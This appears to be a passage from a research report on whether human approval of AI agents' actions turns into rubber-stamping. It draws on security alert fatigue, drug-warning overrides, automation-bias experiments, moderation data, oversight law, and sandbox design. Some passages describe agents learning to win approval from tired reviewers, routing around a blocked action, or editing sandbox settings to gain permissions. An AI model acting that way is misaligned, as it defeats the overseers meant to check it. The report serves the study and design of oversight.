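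Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile. In one survey that Chuvakin quotes, 78% of professionals said that investigating an alert takes at least ten minutes. At ten minutes each, 3,832 alerts would need about 80 people working eight-hour days, and the 38% that teams don't ignore would need about 30. Few SOCs are that large, so respondents probably mean different things by an alert, or by investigating one. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many analysts feel overwhelmed, but not of how many attacks they miss.

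*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. From December 2020 to July 2022, the center's network monitor raised 14.4 million alerts, about 25,000 a day. Failed attacks caused at least 27% of them and benign triggers at least 49%. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of the other 24%. Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, were connected to successful attacks.

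Even that tiny share overstates how visible real attacks usually were, because one of the three attacks produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts. The other two produced 12 and 1. Without the noisy attack, about one alert in a million would have been connected to a successful attack.

The team nevertheless detected all three attacks through the monitor, including one that raised a single alert on a day with nearly 25,000. In that attack, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency. The team had written a rule to detect mining after the monitor missed an earlier incident. This result is better than the base-rate arithmetic would suggest. A rare and specific alert can stand out among thousands of routine ones.

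Yang and colleagues also examined the 11 known successful attacks from the longer period between 2018 and 2022. Four of them triggered no relevant network alert, so more attentive analysts would not have helped much. The attackers in these cases had mostly logged in with stolen accounts and done little that looked unusual on the network. Account owners noticed two of the four attacks, and other people or tools found the other two.

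The 11 attacks are only the ones that somebody eventually discovered. Some of the 24% of alerts without a known cause could have come from attacks that nobody found, so the study can't establish the team's catch rate. It also covers only one research organisation, which has an unusually open network.

It does show how much an attacker can do during a delay. In November 2021, an attacker got into one of the centre's database servers through an account with no password. The first alert came at 3:44 in the morning, two minutes after the break-in, when the server began scanning other organisations' computers. By the time an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, it had tried thousands of passwords on outside machines. In general, attacks tended to start outside working hours, and the team discovered most of them during the day, most often between 8 and 10 in the morning.

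Experiments can measure catch rates because the researchers know which alarms are real. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes a platform for testing how people judge intrusion alarms, on which 51 participants saw alarms that were either 50% or 86% false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance* (2023), by Layman and Roden, reports the results. The two groups didn't differ significantly in the share of real attacks they recognised, but the group with more false alarms took about 40% longer and was right less often when it called an alarm real. Some of that second difference is due to the number of harmless alarms, since a person who misjudges one in ten of them will make more such mistakes when there are more of them.

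The experiment is weak evidence against Axelsson's prediction that people stop responding. It was small and short, participants had to judge every alarm, and 14% of alarms were real even in the harder condition. In the Illinois SOC, about one in 10,000 was real.

Professionals who give an alarm their full attention also do fairly well. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own systems. The employees correctly decided whether an alarm indicated a security problem in 83% of cases, but rarely justified their decision correctly. The figure is imprecise with only 12 people, but it suggests that analysts can usually judge an alarm if they have time to look at it. The Illinois team didn't have that time. After automatic blocking, about 13,800 alerts a day remained.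 Spending one minute on each would have taken 229 hours, and nine people working eight hours each have 72.

### What doctors do with drug warnings

Hospitals and clinics use clinical decision support software that warns doctors about problems with a prescription, such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. A typical warning interrupts the doctor while they are entering the order, and they can change the order or override the warning. These warnings are more like permission prompts than SOC alerts are, because they appear before the action is taken and the person answering usually wants to get on with the task.

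Doctors override a large share of these warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Depending on the study, experts judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. With a range that wide, hospital managers can learn very little from the override rate about how safely their doctors prescribe.

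The type of warning accounts for some of the variation. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined about 157,000 warnings and found that clinicians overrode 53% of them. Reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. They judged 92% of allergy overrides appropriate, perhaps because allergy records are often out of date or list mild side effects, but only 12% of overrides of warnings about patients with poor kidney function. Clinicians overrode more than three-quarters of each of these two types of warning, so the software's designers could not have used override rates to decide which type to remove.

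Inappropriate overrides appear to put patients at greater risk. In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-rides in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) studied 2,448 overridden warnings and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found about 17 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with about 3 per 100 appropriate ones. By these figures, the 18% of overrides that were inappropriate preceded more than half of the actual or potential injuries.

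It is less clear that doctors override warnings because they are tired of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. The records covered drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, such as tests a patient was due for. Each additional reminder during a visit was associated with a 30% drop in the clinician's likelihood of accepting a reminder. Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop.

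Two other results don't fit the usual account of fatigue. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time, as it should have if people became used to them. Ancker and colleagues inferred that the problem was having to pick out the useful alerts from the uninformative ones. A third of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year, and a clinician who had already considered one had little reason to do so again.

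These are associations in ordinary medical records. Patients who set off many reminders tend to be sicker, and a doctor may sensibly postpone a routine test to deal with something urgent. The results also differ from Anthropic's trial, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Both can be right, because clinicians see a few reminders per patient over months, whereas the testers answered dozens of prompts in one sitting. For agents, removing repeated prompts may help more than cutting the reviewer's total workload.

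### Ranking alerts and making some harder to dismiss

If people can't give every warning the same attention, designers can make the serious ones look and behave differently. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same database of dangerous drug combinations. One hospital divided its warnings into three tiers. Doctors had to cancel one of the drugs to get past the most severe warnings. They could override a moderate warning by giving a reason, and the mildest appeared as information that didn't interrupt them. The other hospital showed all its warnings the same way.

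Across about 71,000 warnings, doctors at the hospital with tiers complied with 29% and those at the other hospital with 10%. For the most severe warnings, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the 100% doesn't show that doctors found the warnings more convincing, because the software gave them no other option. Moderate warnings allow a better comparison because doctors at both hospitals could override them, and compliance was also 29% against 10%. Having fewer interruptions may have made doctors take the remaining ones more seriously. But the study compared only two hospitals, which may have differed in other ways, and asking for a reason may itself have discouraged overrides.

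*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial that found a serious drawback to a stricter kind of warning. The warning concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to an alert that was very difficult to get past.

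The strict alert changed prescribing as intended. After 57% of the strict alerts (111 of 194), clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, compared with 14% in the control group (20 of 148). However, the trial ended early because four patients in the strict-alert group had treatment delayed, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. An untreated infection or blood clot can be as dangerous as the bleeding the alert was meant to prevent.

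The 111 prescriptions that clinicians didn't repeat can't be counted as 111 injuries avoided, because most patients who take both drugs don't have a serious bleed. The trial wasn't designed to measure whether the four delays did more harm than those prescriptions would have, but it does show that blocking is not automatically the safe choice. The advice to block an agent's action when no reviewer answers rests on the assumption that waiting does little harm. That is usually true when the action is deleting an old folder, but not when it is restarting a failed server or renewing a security certificate that expires tonight.

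Doctors also have a middle option with these two drugs, which is to prescribe both, lower the warfarin dose and test the patient's blood more often. The patient gets the treatment immediately, and the doctor has a chance to notice trouble before it becomes serious, provided somebody does the blood tests. The same reasoning supports reduced-authority execution.

Chuvakin lists nine ways security teams have tried to reduce or rank their alerts, including grouping related alerts, filtering them, adding background information and scoring them by risk. In Chuvakin's view, several of these help, but none has solved the problem in more than two decades. Ranking is risky because a team with 500 alerts may look at the top five and never reach number 112, the one that mattered.

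Chuvakin argues that the remedy should depend on what is wrong with the alerts. If they are false, the team has to fix the rule that produces them. If they are correct but unimportant, more context can help software or people sort them. If they are hard to judge, automation can collect the evidence that analysts would otherwise request from other departments. If the alerts are good but there are too many, the team may need more staff. Permission prompts can have all of these problems, and a company that always responds by adding reviewers will pay people to approve actions that a better rule would not have flagged.

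Ndichu and colleagues describe an automatic filter called DeepCASE, which groups sequences of security events that occurred in similar circumstances so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. In its own evaluation, DeepCASE cut analysts' workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk of fewer than one event in 100,000. Another filter recognised 99.6% of highly critical alerts at one organisation.

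Even a small error rate in such a filter can matter, because analysts never see the alerts it removes. According to the survey, production systems are typically meant to suppress less than 2% of malicious alerts. At that rate, analysts will almost certainly see at least one alert from an attack that raises hundreds, but they could miss an attack that raises only one, like the cryptocurrency mining in Illinois, up to one time in fifty.

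The evidence from actual use is also thin. Of the 87 core studies that Ndichu and colleagues examined, only a few tested a system in a working SOC, and most of the rest used public datasets or simulations. *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (2025), an earlier review by Tariq and colleagues, organises this research by how people and machines share the work, from full automation to assistance and collaboration. Most of the studies are about choosing what a person should look at, and do not address what should happen to the suspicious file or computer while it awaits review.

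### Quarantine: limiting harm before anyone decides

Security analysts usually rely on quarantine when they have more alerts than they can review. Antivirus software can move a suspicious file to a protected store where nothing can run it, and record where the file came from. An analyst can then examine the file and delete or restore it. Security software can also isolate a whole computer by cutting every network connection except the one the security team uses to investigate and later reconnect it. An analyst still has to judge each case, but the file or computer can do much less harm in the meantime.

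In the Illinois attack, the centre's automatic blocking system detected the attacker scanning for other weak machines inside the organisation and blocked the scans without waiting for anyone. The compromised server continued to attack outside computers until an analyst arrived at 7:11. Isolating the server at the first alert would have prevented most of those attacks, but by then the attacker had already broken in and downloaded files to the server.

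Quarantine doesn't escape the base-rate problem, however. Suppose an alert has probability p of being real, acting immediately avoids harm worth L if it is, and a mistaken quarantine costs C. Quarantining is worthwhile on average when

pL > (1 − p)C.

If 0.2% of alerts are real, as in the example based on Axelsson's figures, automatic quarantine is worthwhile only if stopping a real attack prevents at least about 500 times as much harm as a mistaken quarantine causes. That might be true of holding an unknown email attachment, which inconveniences one person for an hour, but it would rarely be true of disconnecting a server that thousands of people use. So automatic quarantine makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo, or when the team reserves it for alerts that are much more reliable than average.

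The Illinois centre did the latter. Its automatic system blocked outside network addresses only when an alert matched a pattern the team had high confidence in. Even so, it handled 6.5 million alerts, or 45% of the total, without an analyst.

About 2.5 million of the blocked alerts, or 39%, turned out to be benign triggers, so those blocks were unnecessary. Some of these alerts may have come from security companies scanning the centre's network with its permission. Yang and colleagues don't report how much disruption the unnecessary blocks caused. Blocking a hired tester probably does little harm beyond spoiling the test, but a visiting researcher whose connection is blocked could lose a day's work.

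Mistakes can do far more damage when the same software runs on many computers. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software misidentified `svchost.exe`, an essential part of Windows, as a virus and quarantined it. Computers running a common version of Windows XP restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. The Associated Press reported that some hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery. The quarantine was reversible in principle, since the file could be restored, but the affected computers could no longer download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

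The incident is a reason to check what else depends on a file before treating its removal as minor, and to try new quarantine rules on a few machines first. It also helps to explain why organisations are cautious. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most SOCs avoid automated decisions that could disrupt the business because they have seen so many false alarms, so Target's decision to disable automatic deletion was not unusual. Some companies that monitor customers' networks aren't allowed to isolate a computer. One of their analysts explained that they can notify the customer but have no authority to shut down communications.

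### What carries over to agents

The most important difference between an alert and a permission prompt is what happens when nobody responds.

| | Security alert | Drug warning | Permission prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has already happened | The suspicious event | Nothing; the doctor is still entering the order | Nothing; the agent is waiting |
| If nobody responds | Any attack continues | The order remains unfinished | The agent's task stops |
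| Quickest way to clear it | Ignore or close it | Override it | Approve it |

A SOC can leave thousands of alerts unread and its organisation will carry on until one proves serious. An unanswered prompt holds up the developer's own work, so an overloaded developer is more likely to approve it without much thought, much as doctors sometimes override drug warnings. Counting unanswered prompts would therefore miss most of the problem.

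Containment should be easier with agents than with intruders. A SOC starts a quarantine after something suspicious has happened, against an opponent whose access it never planned. An organisation chooses its agent's permissions in advance and can limit a doubtful action before it runs. But the agent is in the middle of a task that somebody wants done. Moving the wrong file may break the next step, and the agent may then try to get the same result another way.

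Reviewers of agent actions will also see benign triggers. A command that deletes a database looks the same whether the database holds test data or customers' records. A developer supervising their own agent often knows which it holds. A central team reviewing requests from many agents would have less background knowledge, like a company monitoring somebody else's network, and would have good reason to refuse or escalate anything it didn't recognise. Sending requests to specialists could therefore increase false blocks, even if the specialists know more about security.

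Agent developers could borrow a method from medicine, in which experts review a sample of overrides and judge whether each was appropriate. It worked for Wong and colleagues because nearly a fifth of the overrides in their study were inappropriate, so a few thousand cases contained hundreds of mistakes. If only one agent action in a thousand is harmful, a sample of a thousand approved prompts would contain about one mistake at most. To learn much about how well people review prompts, auditors would have to sample mainly from the riskiest types of action or plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did.

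## When does human review become a rubber stamp?

Rubber-stamping means approving what a system proposes without judging it. Comparing the approval rates for harmful and harmless actions is a better test for it than the overall approval rate. If the two rates are about the same, a reviewer's approval doesn't help distinguish safe actions from harmful ones. In the experiment with four prompt designs, reviewers who saw only a short description approved 92% of harmless requests and 55% of unsafe ones, so they missed many unsafe requests but were still exercising some judgment.

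Reviewers can also make mistakes while paying attention. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. It leads to omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the machine's wrong advice.

Reviewers may approve a bad proposal because they have too little time, because bad proposals are so rare that they no longer expect them, or because they trust the machine more than their own judgment. These causes often occur together, but researchers have tested each separately. A remedy for one may do little for the others.

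### Too little time

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a real model that did well on about half of the images and poorly on many of the others.

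An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 estimates each).

The countdown did bring people's answers closer to the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance as

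w = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|),

where w is 0 if the expert ignores the AI and 1 if the expert adopts its answer. Someone who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a w of 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. When wrong advice overturned a correct answer, the final estimate was off by 28 percentage points on average with the countdown and 19 without it, but with only 19 cases in each group this difference could easily be due to chance.

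The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 estimates include many for which the AI was right. But the AI also helped experts correct 29 wrong answers, and their average error was smaller with it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to reanalyse the same experiment, reports a similar rise in reliance under time pressure, and less reliance among people with more professional experience.

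Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a long queue. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use agents at work describe conditions closer to a queue. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI produced its output. Some deliberately skipped checks because they thought the stakes were low, while others didn't notice at the time that their checking had lapsed. Participants also said they could keep interacting with an AI without thinking about the content, so a manager can't assume that an active reviewer is judging anything.

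### Errors that almost never come up

People miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. According to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

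This makes the base-rate problem worse, because people also catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. In a thousand searches, they would miss 35 of 500 targets if half the searches contained one, and 3 of 10 if only 1% did. A fiftyfold drop in targets would therefore reduce misses only about twelvefold. If reviewers of agent actions behave similarly, making an agent safer will reduce the number of harmful actions that get past them, but by less than its developers might expect.

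Most attempts to fix this have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including showing searchers which areas they hadn't looked at, filming them, and making them wait before answering. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results.

Planting extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T present in 10% of the real searches. About half of the students did 250 real searches with 50 extra ones scattered among them. Each extra search contained a T and was followed by feedback. The other students got a single block of 50 extra searches, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra searches, and false alarms stayed rare. They also searched a little longer before deciding that there was no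 T.

Many countries already require something similar at airports. Software inserts a fake weapon into an X-ray image of a passenger's bag and tells the screener immediately if they have spotted it. Screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take more training.

When people review agents' actions, the main limitation of this method is that planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In a later experiment by Becker and colleagues, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the kind people were looking for. Planting fake deletion commands might therefore teach reviewers to notice deletions but not uploads of customer data.

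Planted targets can also make people see problems that aren't there. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and the only one that helped, bursts of common targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. In a queue of agent actions, a false alarm would mean blocking an acceptable action. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases improved sensitivity no more than having two people read each scan.

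Approving commands differs from searching images, so these percentages may not apply to it. But each of the 1,053 testers saw only one dangerous command, and that rarity may help explain why so few of them caught it.

### Trusting the machine over one's own judgment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

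| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is with readings where the suggestion was correct, not with unaided readings, so some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI. Its error rate of 30% on the later images would be very high for a real product. A more accurate product would mislead radiologists less often, but they might trust each mistake more.

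A 2025 experiment found a similar pattern, except among experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read brain scans with and without AI. Some scans had a harmless feature that the AI had wrongly marked as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Nine readers are too few to establish that AI mistakes don't sway experts, and they clearly swayed the experts in the mammography study.

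A reviewer can change their mind after seeing a machine's answer without deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed their ratings after seeing AI output said that sometimes it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than their first judgment. When only their confidence in a rating changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

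Showing people less of a model's answer may help keep them from rubber-stamping it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it had got wrong, where they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This pattern didn't appear when people worked on separate parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

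Higher stakes may not help reviewers catch errors. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide but deferred more to wrong AI recommendations, though the increase in deference was only a trend. A permission prompt has the same weakness as the suggested ratings, because the reviewer sees it only after the agent has chosen an action.

### What happens in content moderation

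*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites an estimate that a social media moderator handles 600 to 800 items a day, or roughly 75 to 100 an hour. This leaves 36 to 48 seconds for each item, about as long as people took with the most informative permission prompts.

Explanations can help moderators, but only if they are correct. *BiasX* (2023) tested short explanations of the stereotypes a post implied. Explanations written by people raised moderators' accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and added four to five seconds per post. Explanations written by a model were right for only 60% of the toxic posts that were hardest to judge. On these posts, moderators given the model's explanations were 7.7 percentage points less accurate than those given the human-written ones.

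Evidence on how often moderators agree with machine flags is harder to find, and the closest comes from a different kind of content review. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checked AI-made video ads after automated judges had marked possible faults. The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how the product looked. Labels from people who hadn't seen the findings supported only 46% of those findings. Reviewers may have deferred to the judges, or the judges may have pointed out real faults that people miss on their own.

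The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish a lot of data on moderation, but not the figures needed to tell whether human review is a rubber stamp. According to *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), platforms must report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems, including precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of rule-breaking content that the system caught). These figures don't include how often human moderators overrule the software.

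They are also hard to interpret. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported 100% accuracy but only 52% recall. Both can be true because nearly all posts are harmless. If one post in 10,000 breaks the rules, a system that misses half of the violations is still right about more than 99.99% of posts. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads, which suggests that it measured the two differently.

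The platforms' records are also inconsistent about who makes the decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, but didn't classify any of their decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. X recorded nearly all of its decisions as made without automation, even though it made them almost immediately after people posted. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. If a platform's records don't distinguish a person's decisions from a machine's, nobody outside the company can tell whether its reviewers are rubber-stamping.

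Appeals provide some evidence that many moderation decisions are wrong. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. Independent settlement bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, though they reviewed only about 1,800 disputes.

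Neither figure is an error rate, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and most never appeal. The eight platforms recorded about 630 million decisions in the second half of 2025 alone. Many appeals also concern decisions that software made, so a reversal may be a person correcting a machine.

### Deciding in advance where a model can act

An organisation can ask people to decide where a model is reliable enough to act without them, instead of asking them to check each decision. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this approach with comment moderation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). They recruited 240 online workers and excluded six who did badly on an attention check.

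Most participants could search a set of comments for a word and see which of the matching comments the model considered toxic. If its judgments looked right, they could add the word as a rule. The system would then flag a comment only if it contained one of the chosen words and the model judged it toxic. A comparison group never saw the model and wrote ordinary keyword rules, which flagged every comment containing the word. Lai and colleagues measured precision:

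precision = toxic comments flagged / all comments flagged.

The first of the study's two sets of comments came from Wikipedia, the source of the model's training data. Conditional delegation had higher precision there than either the model alone or the keyword rules. The word "you" shows how the combination can help. It is useless as a keyword rule because it appears in many harmless comments, but the model was good at recognising when someone was using it in a personal attack.

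The second set was from Reddit, and the model hadn't trained on it. Conditional delegation still beat the model alone but didn't beat the keyword rules. The model was worse on this set than on the first. Even when Lai and colleagues counted only its most confident judgments, it flagged about two harmless comments for every three toxic ones. Participants who also saw a list of the words the model relied on most did worse than those who wrote keyword rules, possibly because the list led them to choose common words that were poor rules on Reddit.

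The experiment measured mistakes among flagged comments and did not count toxic comments that no rule covered. Leaving those out is reasonable for volunteer moderators, who can't catch everything, but a similar gap would be serious for an agent that could delete a database. People with no moderation experience could still find areas where the model was more reliable than average.

In Yan's study of an email and travel assistant, users who set rules in advance had less success. Their rules covered four broad categories, whereas Lai's participants could test a narrow rule on real examples before adopting it. Developers who write allow-rules for coding agents might benefit from seeing which past commands a proposed rule would have let through.

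### Limiting a post's audience while it waits for review

Platforms can also keep a suspicious post online but show it to fewer people until someone reviews it, either by ranking it lower in feeds or by not recommending it. If the reviewer clears the post, the platform lifts the limit. This applies reduced-authority execution to a person's post instead of an agent's action. It helps because a post can reach most of its audience before a reviewer gets to it.

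The potential benefit of limiting a post's reach is large. Facebook reported in 2018 that a false rating from its fact-checkers cut a story's later views by more than 80% on average. This is the company's own figure, and it covers stories that fact-checkers had already judged. Limiting reach earlier would also prevent some of the views before the rating, but it would affect posts that turn out to be accurate.

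As with quarantine, the harm from limiting posts depends on how often the flags are right. Assume each limited post loses the same number of views while it waits. If 90% of flags are right, harmless posts lose one view for every nine harmful views prevented. If half are right, harmless posts lose one view for every harmful view prevented. A platform might accept the one-to-one ratio for a video of a violent attack but not for a disputed news story.

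In October 2020, Facebook limited the spread of a *New York Post* story about Joe Biden's family while waiting for fact-checkers to review it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee that the company shouldn't have done so, and that it no longer demotes posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

A platform that limits a post's reach can later restore its ranking, but not the attention it missed. Lifting the limit on Monday doesn't help someone who was announcing a protest planned for Saturday. Users may also never learn that their post was limited. The Digital Services Act gives people in the EU the right to challenge decisions that "shadow ban" their content, but that only helps those who find out. An agent's action can also lose value if it depends on timing, even when the system can fully undo the limit.

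### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. Because an official will make the final decision, an agency can adopt a tool that it might otherwise have had to reject. When the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame the official.

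Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The experiments on automation bias support Green's first claim, although people in them did catch some errors. The second claim is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would have done without an oversight rule. Even weak review is an improvement if they would have used the same algorithm with no reviewer, but it may have done more harm than good if the promise of review got the algorithm approved.

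Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop the system.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Standalone high-risk systems include those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. An agent that ranks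 job applicants would probably be covered, while one that tidies a developer's files usually would not.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that rules like these describe what overseers should be able to do but say little about whether they can realistically do it for each decision. Article 14 lists automation bias as a danger but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could give its reviewers a warning about automation bias and a stop button without ever testing whether they notice planted errors.

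### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can follow, so overseers rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will stick to its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Overseers also lose the skills needed to spot mistakes as they do less of the work themselves. This extends Bainbridge's 1983 argument about industrial automation, that operators who rarely had to intervene were the least prepared when they did.

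They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers use a user's approval in training as evidence that an agent did well, they may reward confident summaries and easily skimmed plans. The agent then becomes better at getting approval from a tired reviewer, whether or not its actions are safer.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that these won't solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong and no interface prevents fatigue at the end of a long session. They also argue that training on people's approval can't guarantee AI that is aligned well enough to need no oversight if those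 people are no longer paying attention.

Mitchell and colleagues make a more convincing case about reviewers' attention than about lasting damage to their skills. Much of the evidence on skills comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. To show that overseeing agents makes people worse at it, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers for months and test them with known errors. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and don't measure it.

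They propose about twenty remedies, including breaks, rotating staff, and making sure that reviewers don't benefit from the approvals they give. They also recommend monitoring reviewers by planting known errors in agents' output, which they acknowledge is a form of workplace surveillance. Several other proposals would reduce the number of reviews. For example, an agent could finish a logical unit of work and show its changes together, instead of asking about each step. This would save attention but wouldn't preserve skills, so they also recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

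### When reviewers do correct machines

Reviewers don't always defer to the machine. In the tumour-cell experiment, AI advice led the experts to move their estimates across the 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 cases, and Rosbach and colleagues concluded that the experts were largely unwilling to abandon their own judgment. Green also notes that, contrary to the general pattern, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These cases and that of the experienced aneurysm readers suggest that reviewers do best when they know the work well and can reach a view without the machine.

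Organisations can encourage this by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. This is practical for a mammogram, which the radiologist can read first, but harder for an agent's action, because a reviewer who works out what the agent should do next has done much of the agent's job. That may be worthwhile before a large bank transfer, but a reviewer who receives 120 requests an hour has only 30 seconds to work out each answer.

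## How can an agent be allowed to act with less reach?

The system around an agent can limit the damage from a mistaken action even if nobody reviews the action properly. It can restrict the files, websites and accounts the agent can use, keep the agent's changes provisional until someone accepts them, or hold messages and payments before sending them. Each method limits only some harms. For example, a sandbox can keep an agent from overwriting files outside its project, but not from spending money through an account it is allowed to use.

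### How a sandbox confines a command

Claude Code's sandbox limits shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses for tasks such as running programs and moving files. The operating system enforces these limits while a command runs. This is more reliable than checking the command's text, because the limits also cover any script or program the command starts.

According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, by default. Even inside the project folder, it can't write to some files, including Claude Code's settings and the scripts Git runs automatically. If a command could edit these, it could give itself more permissions or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

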